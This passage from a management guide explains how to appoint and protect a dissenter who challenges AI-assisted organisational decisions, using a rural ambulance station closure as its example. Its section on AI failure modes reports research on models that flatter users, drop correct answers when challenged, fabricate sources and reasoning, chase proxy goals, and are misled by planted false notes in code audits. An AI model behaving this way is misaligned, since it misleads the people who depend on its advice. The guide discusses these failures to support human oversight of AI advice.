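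A pool of six to eight trained people is more practical. If six people share twelve full memos a year, each writes two, which is enough to improve with practice. The organisation should draw a name at random from the members who know the subject and have no stake in the result. It should avoid pairing managers who will soon review each other's proposals, since each would have a reason to go easy on the other.

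An outsider has less to fear from the decision owner. The fleet manager came from another district, so closing Milldale could not affect her budget or her daily working relationships. The 2011 bank guidance likewise advised banks to seek criticism from outside the business line that uses a model. But outsiders need longer to learn the facts, and colleagues may dismiss them for not knowing how things work. An external consultant who hopes for another contract may also be less independent than an employee with a secure job.

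Two people can make up for each other's weaknesses. One might know the district and doubt the closure, while the other has no connection to it and can test the forecast. They should look for problems separately before they compare notes. One of them should sign the memo so that neither can assume the other has checked the bridge. (Some organisations go further and keep a permanent dissent unit, and others have software write the objections. Later sections take up both.)

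The extra person has to earn their cost. Take the large decision in the previous section, with a 10% chance that the recommendation is wrong, a $5 million loss if it is, and $1 million forgone if dissent overturns a right one. Suppose that a second dissenter adds $5,000 to the cost, raises the chance of overturning a wrong recommendation from 0.30 to 0.40, and raises the chance of overturning a right one from 0.05 to 0.07. The extra gain is

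0.10 × 0.10 × $5,000,000 − 0.90 × 0.02 × $1,000,000 − $5,000 = $27,000

If the value forgone stays at a fifth of the possible loss, adding a second person breaks even at a possible loss of about $780,000. That is above the two-tier rule's $600,000 threshold for a full memo, so most organisations would want a pair only for their largest decisions. These inputs are guesses, and the gain disappears if the second person mostly repeats the first one's points.

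### Paying for independent judgment

A capable dissenter with no stake in the recommendation may still decide that examining it closely isn't worth the effort. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) use a short model to explain why a rational person might follow an AI even when they could do better alone.

Let *h* be the chance that a person would be right after working through the problem, and *a* the chance that the AI is right. Let *e* be what the effort costs that person, and *s* the difference it makes to them personally whether the decision turns out right or wrong. Working through the problem raises their expected reward by (*h* − *a*) × *s* and costs them *e*, so it is worth their while only if

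*h* − *a* > *e* / *s*

Suppose a memo costs the dissenter $3,000 worth of evenings and neglected work, and being right instead of wrong is worth $15,000 to her. She would have to be 20 percentage points more likely than the AI to be right before the work paid off for her. The organisation has $5 million at stake, so it would want her to spend the same $3,000 for an improvement of only 0.06 percentage points. She might therefore skip the memo even if she is neither lazy nor overawed by the AI, because she bears the cost and the organisation gets nearly all of the benefit.

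The researchers propose a bonus for people who work out the answer themselves and get it right. A bonus of *e* / *h* exactly cancels the problem. If the dissenter would be right 75% of the time, the bonus is $4,000, or $3,000 on average, because she receives it only when she is right.

In one experiment, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or solved the problem themselves. One group earned 6p for every correct answer. A second earned 3p for every correct answer, plus a 3p bonus if they had solved the problem themselves. The third also earned 3p for every correct answer, but their bonus for solving a problem correctly themselves was 6p and applied only when the AI's confidence was low. People in all three groups could earn at most £1.80 each.

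| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Same, on photographs where the AI beats people | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Chose to solve the problem, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Correct answers, all photographs | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct answers, where people beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

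Both bonuses made people far less willing to accept the AI's answer, including on photographs where the AI did better than they did. The flat bonus also led many people to say they would solve a problem themselves and then copy the AI's answer. Some may have agreed with that answer, but several admitted that they would have left the problem to the AI if not for the money. The targeted bonus worked better, but it took more mental effort and people completed fewer photographs.

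The evidence that the targeted bonus improved accuracy is weaker than the paper suggests. Holstein and colleagues report a statistically significant overall gain after weighting the participants, but the gain was 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, a difference that small would not ordinarily be distinguishable from chance. The change in people's willingness to accept the AI's answer was much larger and more convincing.

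An organisation that pays a flat fee for every objection should therefore expect a lot of objections. Time and money are better spent on cases where a person is likely to add something, such as those the AI's data doesn't cover. The two-tier rule already partly does this.

Rewarding only successful dissent creates a different problem, which gets worse as the AI improves, much as Bastani and Cachon found for oversight in general. As a simplified example, suppose the AI is wrong 10% of the time and dissent overturns 30% of its wrong recommendations. Then 3 memos in 100 correct a mistake, and a dissenter whose work costs her $3,000 per memo would need $100,000 for each correction to break even. If the AI were wrong only 1% of the time, she would need $1 million per correction and, at two memos a year, would wait an average of more than 160 years to receive it.

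Knowledge at Wharton says that when vigilance becomes this expensive, rational leaders might limit their use of the AI, accept its occasional failures or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert. It also advises them to build jobs around judging when to trust the AI, instead of asking people to check everything. Requiring dissent only on major decisions fits that advice. The organisation can pay the dissenter for her time whatever she finds, then judge the quality of her work separately.

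### Making people answerable for the right thing

In his RAND commentary, Lim reports that study participants showed less automation bias, a form of overreliance, when researchers made them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. He recommends that every AI system have a documented human owner, a person rather than a committee, who answers for its performance.

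The decision owner already has that kind of responsibility under a dissent obligation, and extending it to the dissenter would be a mistake. If the organisation blamed her for every failure she didn't predict, she could protect herself by listing every disaster she could imagine. If it blamed her for every warning that came to nothing, she would write down only what everyone already knew.

It can fairly hold her responsible for reading the evidence, speaking to the people she said she had spoken to, getting the memo's facts right, and making its objections specific enough to check. Her rating shouldn't depend on how many objections she raised or whether the decision owner changed his mind. An honest report that she looked hard and found only one weak point should count as good work.

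### Appraisal, time and access to data

None of the research above tested a set of rules for protecting dissenters. The rules suggested here are based on the banking regulators' conditions and the incentive problem, and organisations should treat them as a starting point.

Someone other than the decision owner should assess the memo. At the ambulance service, the chief executive also appraises the fleet manager, so she has a reason to go easy on him in her memo. The chair of the board could assess the memo instead, and the chief executive could leave it out of the fleet manager's annual review. The chief executive may still punish her less visibly, such as by passing her over for a good project. The chair should therefore check each dissenter's ratings, pay and assignments a year later and ask about any sudden decline. There will be too few dissenters each year to show a statistical pattern,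 so the chair has to look at individual cases and talk to the people involved.

The dissenter also needs time freed from her other work. A full memo might take four days over two weeks. If she still has to run her fleet at full speed, the organisation has left her to absorb the extra work, and the model predicts that she will look less closely. Her manager should agree before she starts which tasks will wait or go to somebody else.

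The dissenter should be able to see everything the people who prepared the recommendation could see: the input data, the instructions they gave the AI, its test results, earlier versions of its answer and the options it dropped. She also needs permission to question staff without going through the decision owner. Personal or confidential data may call for a supervised reading or a version with the names removed, but the organisation should settle this before the first case, because an argument about permissions could easily use up her two weeks.

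Suppliers can be a harder obstacle. The Federal Reserve warns in the 2026 guidance that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology behind a product it buys, because some components are proprietary. A customer has the most bargaining power before it signs, so the contract should guarantee test results and a named technical contact for dissenters. If the supplier refuses, the dissenter can still compare the system's past forecasts with what happened. The memo should then list what she asked for and didn't get, so that the decision owner knows which parts of the recommendation nobody in the organisation could check.

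## Arguing why the recommendation may fail

Once the fleet manager has the forecast and the call data, she has to work out how closing Milldale could go wrong. Most people find this hard because they are too sure of what they believe. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports on a test of about 2,000 national security officials. Statements they thought had a 90% chance of being true were true only 58% of the time, and 96% of the officials would have done better if they had been less certain of every answer. The test measured intuition, so their considered advice at work may be better.

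### From a recommendation to a few claims

The dissenter can go about it in five steps:

1. Restate the recommendation at its strongest. In half a page, she writes down what the AI recommends, which options it compared and the best reasons for following it. Whoever prepared the recommendation confirms that she has it right, so that she doesn't spend a week attacking something nobody proposed.
2. Run a premortem alone. She imagines that the organisation followed the recommendation a year ago and that it failed badly. She spends 20 minutes writing down every reason she can think of.
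3. Repeat the premortem with others. Four or five people who know different parts of the work read the half-page and write their own lists in silence. Then each reads out one reason at a time until the lists run out.
4. Sort the causes. She merges duplicates and notes how much harm each cause would do, how likely it is and whether the organisation could do anything about it.
5. Turn the two or three gravest causes into claims that someone can check before the decision.

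Nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence. The premortem comes from the psychologist Gary Klein, who describes it in *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007). The leader tells a team that its project has "failed spectacularly", and the members write down why, including things they would normally leave out for fear of being impolite. In one session, a man who had been silent through a long kickoff meeting said that an algorithm wouldn't easily fit on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

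The dissenter works alone first because groups tend to come up with fewer distinct ideas than the same number of people working separately, according to a meta-analysis of brainstorming cited in *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020). In that paper's experiment with 43 students, premortems done alone and in groups had similar effects on confidence in a plan, but the sample was too small to rule out a difference.

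Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who used premortems in government, warn that the results may leak or that participants may use the exercise to water down a plan. They ran theirs quietly and kept no written record. A dissent obligation needs a record, but the signed memo is enough, so the group can throw away its rough lists of reasons for failure.

### An objection that someone can check

"The model may be biased" is a common objection to AI advice, and a nearly useless one. The decision owner can only reply that he has noted it. The fleet manager could rewrite it like this:

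| Part | What she writes |
|---|---|
| Cause | The forecaster learned journey times from the ambulances' tracking logs. The signal drops out on the hill roads east of Milldale, so many slow journeys are missing. |
| Effect | The forecast makes those roads look faster than they are and understates the delay from closing Milldale. |
| Sign to look for | On last year's calls to the hill villages, crews arrived at least a minute later, on average, than the forecaster predicted. |
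| Check | The control room compares the predictions with the arrival times that crews reported by radio on the last 200 of those calls. This takes half a day. |

If the check finds a gap of ten seconds, she deletes the objection, but if it finds 90 seconds, the chief executive has to deal with a fact about his own ambulances. The one-minute threshold should be roughly the gap at which another station would become the better one to close, which she can work out by trying different values for the assumption.

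### What imagining failure adds

Klein's article is the source of a much-repeated claim that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability "to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". He attributes it to a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. According to Collins, in *The premortem*, that study found only that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good, so the extra ones could be worthless.

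Collins calls the academic literature on premortems thin, but he describes one experiment that did judge quality. Gallop and colleagues (2016) gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks and suggest changes, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed more effective changes. They were also better at spotting the rare, serious problems that planners had missed in the real project the exercise was based on.

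This is the most encouraging result for a dissent memo because it concerns professionals and the content of their objections, but it comes from a single experiment about a torpedo. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US nuclear sites, also reviewed 39 premortems at the Savannah River Site. It concluded that the technique had greatly improved teams' ability to identify risks, but the practitioners were judging their own method.

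Collins reports that Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then wrote solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. They may have fixed the plan, or writing down a fix for each problem may have reassured them. A dissenter who attaches a remedy to every objection may reassure the decision owner in the same way, so each remedy should be as easy to check as the objection it answers.

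### Reasons against one's own answer

Long before the premortem, psychologists studied a simpler exercise in which people think of reasons why their own answer might be wrong. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. Each person chose an answer and gave the probability that it was right. The researchers were studying calibration, or how closely people's confidence matches their accuracy. When well-calibrated people are 80% sure of their answers, they are right about 80% of the time.

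In the first experiment, 68 people answered some questions normally and others after listing every reason they could find for and against both answers. Listing reasons made them much better calibrated, and most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers they gave a probability of 90% or more. In the second experiment, 200 people chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. Writing a reason for the answer made no difference, presumably because people were already thinking of such reasons. Writing a reason against it improved calibration significantly, but writing one of each did not.

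The last result surprised the researchers, who noticed that when people wrote both reasons, the reason against often just qualified the reason for. Asking another 44 people to give both reasons before choosing an answer didn't help either.

This creates a problem for the first step of the procedure, in which the dissenter writes out the case for the recommendation. If she then writes her objections as replies to that case, they may become minor qualifications to it. It seems wise to put the half-page away before starting the premortem, and to avoid a form with side-by-side "for" and "against" columns. Each objection should make sense to someone who hasn't read the AI's reasons.

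Koriat and colleagues also found that the task was unexpectedly hard. They had to exclude 11 people from the group asked to write reasons against their answer, because those people wrote only or mostly reasons for it. (The improvement was still significant with them included.) If volunteers struggle to argue against their own answer to a trivia question, a manager with one evening to spare will probably struggle to argue against a forecast she finds convincing.

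The benefit doesn't always extend to experts predicting their own results. *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, 2010) reports that lawyers who listed reasons why they might not achieve their goals in a case did not become better calibrated.

### How many objections to ask for

*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) found that asking people for ten reasons against a view can have the opposite of the intended effect. The paper studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was once you know it. In the second experiment, 79 students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Most were told who had won, and some of those had to list ways the other side could have won. They then said how likely they would have thought the result if they hadn't known it.

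| What students did | Average chance they gave the winner |
|---|---|
| Read the story without the result | 48% |
| Read the result, listed nothing | 58% |
| Read the result, listed 2 ways it could have gone differently | 54% |
| Read the result, had to list 10 | 68% |

Students who had to list ten ways the Gurkhas could have won found the actual result more inevitable than students who listed none. In the first experiment, those who had to list ten managed fewer than seven on average. The researchers think people treat difficulty as evidence, so someone who struggles to think of a seventh way concludes that the Gurkhas probably couldn't have won.

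Listing two ways didn't backfire, but it didn't clearly help. The difference between 54% and 58% was not statistically significant.

*Debiasing the hindsight bias* describes similar results for a college football game and the 2000 US presidential election. Listing 12 ways the event could have gone differently increased hindsight bias, unless people attributed the difficulty of listing them to their own lack of knowledge. The evidence is weaker for predictions about future events. Sanna and Schwarz (2004) reported that listing reasons they might do poorly helped students overcome overconfidence before a real exam. But Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018) failed to replicate this in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*.

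These studies are evidence against requiring a set number of objections in a dissent memo. A dissenter who has to fill in ten numbered boxes could end up more convinced by the recommendation than when she started. Asking for her two or three most serious objections, and accepting one if she finds only one, avoids this risk and keeps the decision owner's reply manageable. If she gets stuck, she should assume that she doesn't know enough yet and call someone who does.

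The experiments don't justify a strict limit on the number of reasons. The people who became more certain had struggled to write the list themselves, whereas the decision owner only reads it. A group can also produce a long list without anyone struggling. In Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, 68 people in ten teams found an average of 17.8 distinct reasons per team why their video games might fail, which is fewer than three per person. If the fleet manager finds five serious problems, she should report all five.

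### Why lower confidence is not enough

The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) proposes calibration as a standard measure of whether an attempt to reduce bias has worked, but accepts that good calibration doesn't guarantee a good decision. A decision owner may become less confident and still make the same decision.

Take the earlier large decision, with $5 million lost if a wrong recommendation stands (*L*) and $1 million forgone if a right one falls (*G*). The decision owner should follow the recommendation only if the chance that it is right is higher than

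*L* / (*L* + *G*) = 5 / 6, or about 83%

The decision-maker still goes ahead if a memo lowers his confidence from 95% to 85%, but rejects the recommendation if the memo lowers it to 80%.

If every memo lowered his confidence to 80%, whether or not the recommendation was sound, he would reject every recommendation. Over 100 such decisions, that would cost the organisation $40 million if the AI is right 90% of the time. To be useful, a memo has to lower his confidence more when the recommendation is wrong than when it is sound. The student experiments can't show whether premortems do this, because they measured confidence in a plan, not how the plan turned out.

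Doubt also doesn't necessarily lead to action. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people tried to predict sports results, meet a health goal or solve anagrams. Premortems lowered their confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but made them no more likely to act to improve their results. People also tended to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck, rather than on their own skill or effort.

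A team that runs a premortem on its own proposal may also blame outside events, such as storms, strikes and recessions. The dissenter should do the sorting also because she has less reason to protect the team. If every cause on the list lies outside the organisation, she should ask what the organisation would have done wrong.

The video game teams found faults of their own, including games that were too complex, and proposed almost as many remedies as reasons for failure, but few scaled back their designs. The procedure ends with claims to check before the decision because a list of reasons is easy to ignore on its own.

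### Failures particular to AI advice

A premortem draws on what people already know about projects, so it may miss faults that are more typical of AI systems. The dissenter can use the list below to look for these. She should read it after her own premortem, because starting with it might narrow her search.

| Failure mode | Question to ask | At the ambulance service |
|---|---|---|
| The case is unlike the training data | How did the system do on past cases that resembled this one? | Has it ever forecast a station closure, or only ordinary traffic? |
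| Data are outdated or missing | What has changed since the last record, and what was never in the records? | Does it know about the bridge repairs? |
| The system pursues a proxy goal | If it achieved exactly what it was told to, could we still be unhappy? | Could the average response time hold up while cardiac patients wait longer? |
| Its support is invented | Does each source exist, and does it contain what the AI attributes to it? | Can anyone find the study of rural closures in its summary? |
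| It agrees with the user | Would it recommend the same thing if we had seemed to want the opposite? | Did the request mention that the board hoped to sell the Milldale site? |

The most detailed recent evidence comes from software security. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how language models look for security flaws in code when another program supplies notes about it. They ran 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations, and made some of the notes false. The task is far from a board's work, but it has known answers, so errors are easy to see.

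Their review of earlier work shows why a good test score may not carry over to unfamiliar cases. Researchers have repeatedly found that systems for detecting flaws in code do far worse under realistic conditions than on the benchmarks their developers first used. In one study, leading models had learned features unrelated to the flaws and couldn't tell a faulty piece of code from its repaired version. A supplier's overall accuracy figure is therefore a poor answer to the first question in the table.

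In Liu and Gao's own experiment, some false notes about code assured the model that a missing safety check was present, while others warned that a check was missing when it was there. The false assurances lowered the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same code. The false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. An old record that shows the bridge as open is also a false assurance, though the study didn't test outdated records. The dissenter should start with the inputs that make the recommendation look safe, since the AI may have accepted those without checking. Telling the models to be more sceptical didn't reliably help. Checking each note separately and showing the model which ones were false improved one model's accuracy by 12 points, but a second model's gain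 was smaller and not significant.

In a small pilot in the same paper, completing a checklist seems to have become something like a proxy goal, replacing the task of finding the flaw. A model judged 10 of 30 pairs of faulty and repaired code correctly without notes, and 11 with them. When the researchers presented the notes as a checklist, the model got only five or six right, because it declared more code safe after working through the list. With 30 pairs, this result is only suggestive. Zackrison's *The Hidden Risk in AI-Supported Decisions* (2026), a commentary by a management lecturer, suggests asking whether the team is "optimizing for the wrong outcome", though this is advice from experience and not a research finding.

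Invented support for a recommendation is hard to notice just by reading it. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as facts. They mention lawyers who unknowingly filed a court brief with six citations to nonexistent cases. Liu and Gao cite a study in which models reached correct verdicts about code but often supported them with fabricated or unverifiable reasoning. A false source therefore doesn't prove the recommendation wrong, but it leaves the decision owner with one less reason to believe it. The dissenter should open every source that the recommendation depends on, even if she agrees with the conclusion.

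Ibrahim and colleagues warn that sycophancy, the tendency of AI to agree with users, can reinforce what people already believe and discourage them from evaluating the answer. Asking the AI whether it is sure is a bad test, because research that Liu and Gao cite shows that models often abandon a correct answer when challenged, even with an invalid argument. In their pilot, asking the model to reconsider its verdicts in light of the concerns in the notes changed seven verdicts, and five of those changes wrongly flagged repaired code.

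The dissenter can find the original request to the AI and delete any hint of what the organisation wanted. She then runs the edited request several times in new sessions, and several more times with the opposite preference added. If the recommendation changes with the preference, it mostly reflected what the managers had told the AI, and the memo should include both versions.

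## Finding whose perspective is missing

The second question in a dissent memo is whose perspective is missing. Six managers had read the Milldale forecast and found it clear, so they might have answered "nobody's". But a perspective can be missing in three ways:

- Nobody consulted some of the people the decision affects. The care homes across the river would have learned about the closure from the newspaper.
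- The AI's data leave some people out. The forecaster learned from ambulance call-outs, so it knows nothing of people who expected a long wait and drove to hospital instead.
- A colleague knew something relevant, but it never reached the discussion. A dispatcher may know which hill villages the crews struggle to find at night.

These absences need different remedies. Better data could add the missing drivers to the forecast, but someone would still have to ring the care homes to give the residents a say.

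### Tracing who the decision affects

The dissenter can start with four questions. Who gains from the decision, who loses, who will have to operate the new arrangement, and who will repair the damage if it goes wrong? She then checks each answer against the AI's data and against the list of people who have had a say. The fleet manager's first attempt might look like this:

| Who | In the forecaster's data? | Had a say? |
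|---|---|---|
| Gain: residents of the town that gets Milldale's crews | Yes | No |
| Lose: residents of the three care homes | Only when someone called an ambulance | No |
| Lose: people who drive themselves to hospital | No | No |
| Operate: night crews at the next station | Journey times only | No |
| Repair: emergency doctors who treat patients who arrive late | No | No |

If an AI has taken over a judgment that people used to make, she should add those people to the list. In *De-Risking Automated Decisions*, a guide for organisations, Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022) point out that front-line staff can adapt to a customer's situation and use common sense when the rules don't fit. Automating the decision removes that discretion, and the developers who build the system may not know the business. The duty officer who used to plan the stations' cover by hand may remember why Milldale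 has a station.

To find gaps in the data, the dissenter can ask what has to happen before a person appears in it. She should also break down any average, because an average can hide a small group that loses a lot. Closing Milldale would add 40 seconds to the average response time. That could mean 40 seconds on every call, or 10 seconds on 95% of calls and just over ten minutes on the other 5%. The managers would probably want to know which it is, and where the slower 5% of calls would come from.

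If she only has time for five conversations, she should favour people who could lose a lot, barely appear in the data and couldn't easily get the decision reversed later. That puts the care homes first and the night crews second. The people who gain can usually wait, since their case is already in the recommendation. This procedure is a suggestion based on reasoning and has not been tested.

### What colleagues know but don't mention

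Psychologists study the third absence with a task called a hidden profile, in which a group can identify the best choice only by pooling what each member alone knows. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) gave this task to 215 students in 81 teams, who had to choose a pilot for an airline. There were ten facts about each of four candidates, but each person saw only six of them.

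| | What each person saw | What the team knew together |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma, the best candidate | 3 good points, 3 bad | 7 good points, 3 bad |
| Each of the other three | 4 good points, 2 bad | 4 good points, 6 bad |

Everyone saw the same bad points about Gamma, but each person saw different good ones. The reverse was true of the other candidates. Someone who relied on their own information would therefore wrongly reject Gamma, and a vote would lead to the same mistake.

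Teams of three without AI chose Gamma in 7 of 25 cases, about what would be expected from guessing. The researchers had told them that each member held facts the others lacked, so a general reminder to share information was not enough. On average, these teams mentioned 58% of the facts that everyone had but 39% of those that only one member had.

Other teams had a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. When the chatbot had all the facts, 19 of 28 teams chose Gamma, the correct choice. When it had only one member's share and two people had the rest, 8 of 28 did. These teams mentioned 58% of the facts that only one member had, yet they did no better than teams without AI. In all eight teams that chose Gamma, at least one person had preferred it before the discussion.

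The success of the fully informed chatbot is less encouraging than it looks. It recommended Gamma, and most teams accepted its advice, so the experiment doesn't show that they had become better at weighing the facts. An organisation's AI will rarely know everything its staff know. The Milldale forecaster, which didn't know about the bridge, was closer to the chatbot that held one share. (These were students with half an hour to discuss an unfamiliar job, and today's models are much stronger, but a stronger model still can't use a fact that nobody gives it.)

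A dissenter can write to each person who knows part of the work rather than rely on the meeting to bring facts out. She asks, "What do you know about these five stations that isn't in the forecast?" and puts the answers in one table, with a row for each station.

She should ask about all five because some of the missing facts may favour an option that the managers have rejected, as the hidden good points about Gamma did. If she looks only for faults in closing Milldale, she may never hear that the lease at Ashby Road runs out next year. That would make Ashby Road cheaper to close, and the forecast of response times doesn't cover it. (Software can also help an outnumbered member put their case, which a later section covers.)

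### Imagining a view and asking for it

A busy dissenter who imagines the care homes' perspective instead of ringing them may not judge it any more accurately for having tried. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 24 experiments in which people tried to take someone else's perspective, on tasks from spotting fake smiles to predicting which films someone would like. It found no consistent improvement in accuracy and, if anything, a slight fall. In a survey of 336 people for the same paper, about two-thirds had predicted that the approach would help people judge another person's thoughts or preferences more accurately.

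Their 25th experiment, with 104 couples, also tested asking the other person. One partner predicted how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements, on a seven-point scale. Some predictors used whatever method they liked. Others spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it, and the rest spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

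| Method | Exact predictions out of 20 | Predictors' own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever they liked | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagining their partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asking about half the statements | 6.4 and 7.4 (two groups) | 13.5 and 14.5 |
| Asking about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

People who asked about everything heard the answers before predicting them, so it is not surprising that they made more than twice as many exact predictions as people who relied on imagining. But confidence ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. This should worry a dissenter, because a manager who has imagined the residents' view may feel as sure of it as one who has spoken to them.

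Asking improved accuracy only on the statements the couples had discussed. These statements were deliberately unrelated to one another, so a dissenter may learn more about related topics from real answers, but she shouldn't count on it. If she asks the care homes only about emergencies, she may not learn that they also rely on Milldale's crews to lift residents who have fallen.

Imagination still helps her write the questions. She can picture a night at the care home and wonder who lets the crew in, then ring the home to find out.

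The couples had no reason to mislead each other, but people affected by a real decision often have one. A care home manager might exaggerate the danger to keep the station open. The dissenter should ask not only for opinions but also for facts that someone can check, such as how many ambulances came last year and how long they took.

### Simulated stakeholders

Another shortcut is to instruct a language model to answer as, for example, an 84-year-old care home resident. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tests how well such personas represent people. It compares four models with 3,200 people in the United States, across 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. For each identity, the researchers collected answers from members of the group and from outsiders who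 imitated them.

When the models were asked what life is like for a group and answered as a non-binary person or a person with impaired vision, their answers were more often closer to the outsiders' imitations than to what members of the group wrote. The same was true of some other groups, including White people. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". The researchers think this pattern arises because online text about a group often comes from outsiders, and its authors rarely state their own identity. The pattern did not appear when the models judged whether a message was offensive.

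The models also made members of a group sound too alike. In 100 answers to a question, the two GPT models typically covered only three of five possible positions. Raising the randomness setting didn't solve this, because GPT-4 started writing nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's.

These were models from 2023, but newer ones have a related problem. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a preprint under review, tested two Claude and two Llama models on real survey data from the US and 63 countries. Each model received a respondent's characteristics, such as age, sex and education, and predicted that person's answers. No model beat the best simple statistical prediction from the same characteristics. In the US data, political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models'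 answers. When the researchers used the simulated answers to choose which group to target, they picked the wrong group in 50–72% of cases, and the larger models did no better.

Chen and colleagues present this exaggeration as the opposite of flattening, but the two can occur together. The share of variation that a characteristic explains is

variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

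If the real variation is 1.5 between groups and 98.5 within them, the between-group share is 1.5%. A model that removes nine-tenths of the variation within groups raises that share to 13%, even if it gets the differences between groups right. If it also doubles those differences, which quadruples the variation between groups, the share becomes 38%. A dissenter who consulted such a model would hear that care home residents all think alike and disagree sharply with everyone else.

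The best evidence for simulation comes from a narrower task. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked models what percentage of a group, such as women, would find an online comment toxic. For women, a single estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own yes-or-no answers. That is a low bar, though. If 70% of women would say yes, the average of four answers will typically miss by about 23 percentage points:

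√(0.7 × 0.3 / 4) ≈ 0.23

The models' errors were also larger for more specific groups and generally for smaller ones. People did better than most models at judging where men's and non-binary people's views differed. Amin and colleagues don't argue for replacing participation, and they warn against extending their results to contested policy questions without testing.

A dissenter needs facts that nobody in the room knows, and rarely needs a group's average opinion. For example, she may need to know that the only other road to a care home has a locked gate. A model can't supply that fact unless it is in its training text or in material someone gave it.

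Simulation may still help her think of people to ask. *Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests using personas to identify who might experience a proposal differently and anticipate objections. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) recommends simulation for finding potential risks but not for replacing people. Wang and colleagues found that personas built from random everyday details usually produced the widest range of answers, without relying on race, gender, age or disability. "A carer who works nights and has no car" may therefore be a better prompt than "an elderly woman".

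The dissenter can't be sure that the resulting list includes everyone. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026), which used simulated stakeholders to predict harms from chatbot companions, warns that such simulations may miss harms rooted in cultural, emotional or marginalised perspectives. The managers have often missed those perspectives too.

She should keep simulated quotations out of the memo. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) notes that replacing people with simulated research can silence them while creating the illusion that they took part. A board that reads a moving paragraph from an invented resident may forget that nobody has rung the home. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) goes further and argues that nobody should simulate a population without its participation. If the care homes are willing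 to help build a simulation, the fleet manager can ask them about the station directly instead.

### Impact assessments required by law

Some organisations must by law answer part of this question. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk AI system. It applies mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must identify the groups the system is likely to affect and the specific harms those groups could suffer, and set out what they will do if the harms occur, including how they will handle complaints.

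This duty doesn't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect in July moved the Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The December 2027 date is the relevant one for Article 27 because it covers the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring.

Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they start using an automated decision system. The assessment is a scored questionnaire about the system's effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, and about whom the department has consulted inside and outside government. The score places the system at one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter requirements.

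Neither assessment replaces the dissenter's tracing. Article 27 requires an organisation to name the affected groups but not to speak to them. The Act's preamble does suggest involving their representatives. Both assessments also cover a system rather than a single decision, so an assessment of the ambulance forecaster might list "rural patients" without mentioning three care homes and a bridge. If an assessment exists, the dissenter can start with its list of groups and check who is missing from it in this case.

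### Speaking for people nobody asked

The dissenter will often have to write about people she couldn't reach. She can say that nobody consulted them and describe how the decision might affect them, but she shouldn't claim to know their opinion. The memo should make clear where each statement comes from:

| Basis | What the fleet manager could write |
|---|---|
| The process | "Nobody from the service has spoken to the three care homes." |
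| Records | "Our crews went to these homes 61 times last year." |
| A conversation | "The managers of two homes told me that only one member of staff is on duty at night. I have not spoken to any residents." |
| Her own inference | "I expect families to object, but I haven't asked any." |

She should write "The residents oppose the closure" in the memo only if the residents have said so. She should also state how many she asked and how she found them, because a manager may not share the residents' view and the first resident to answer may not be typical.

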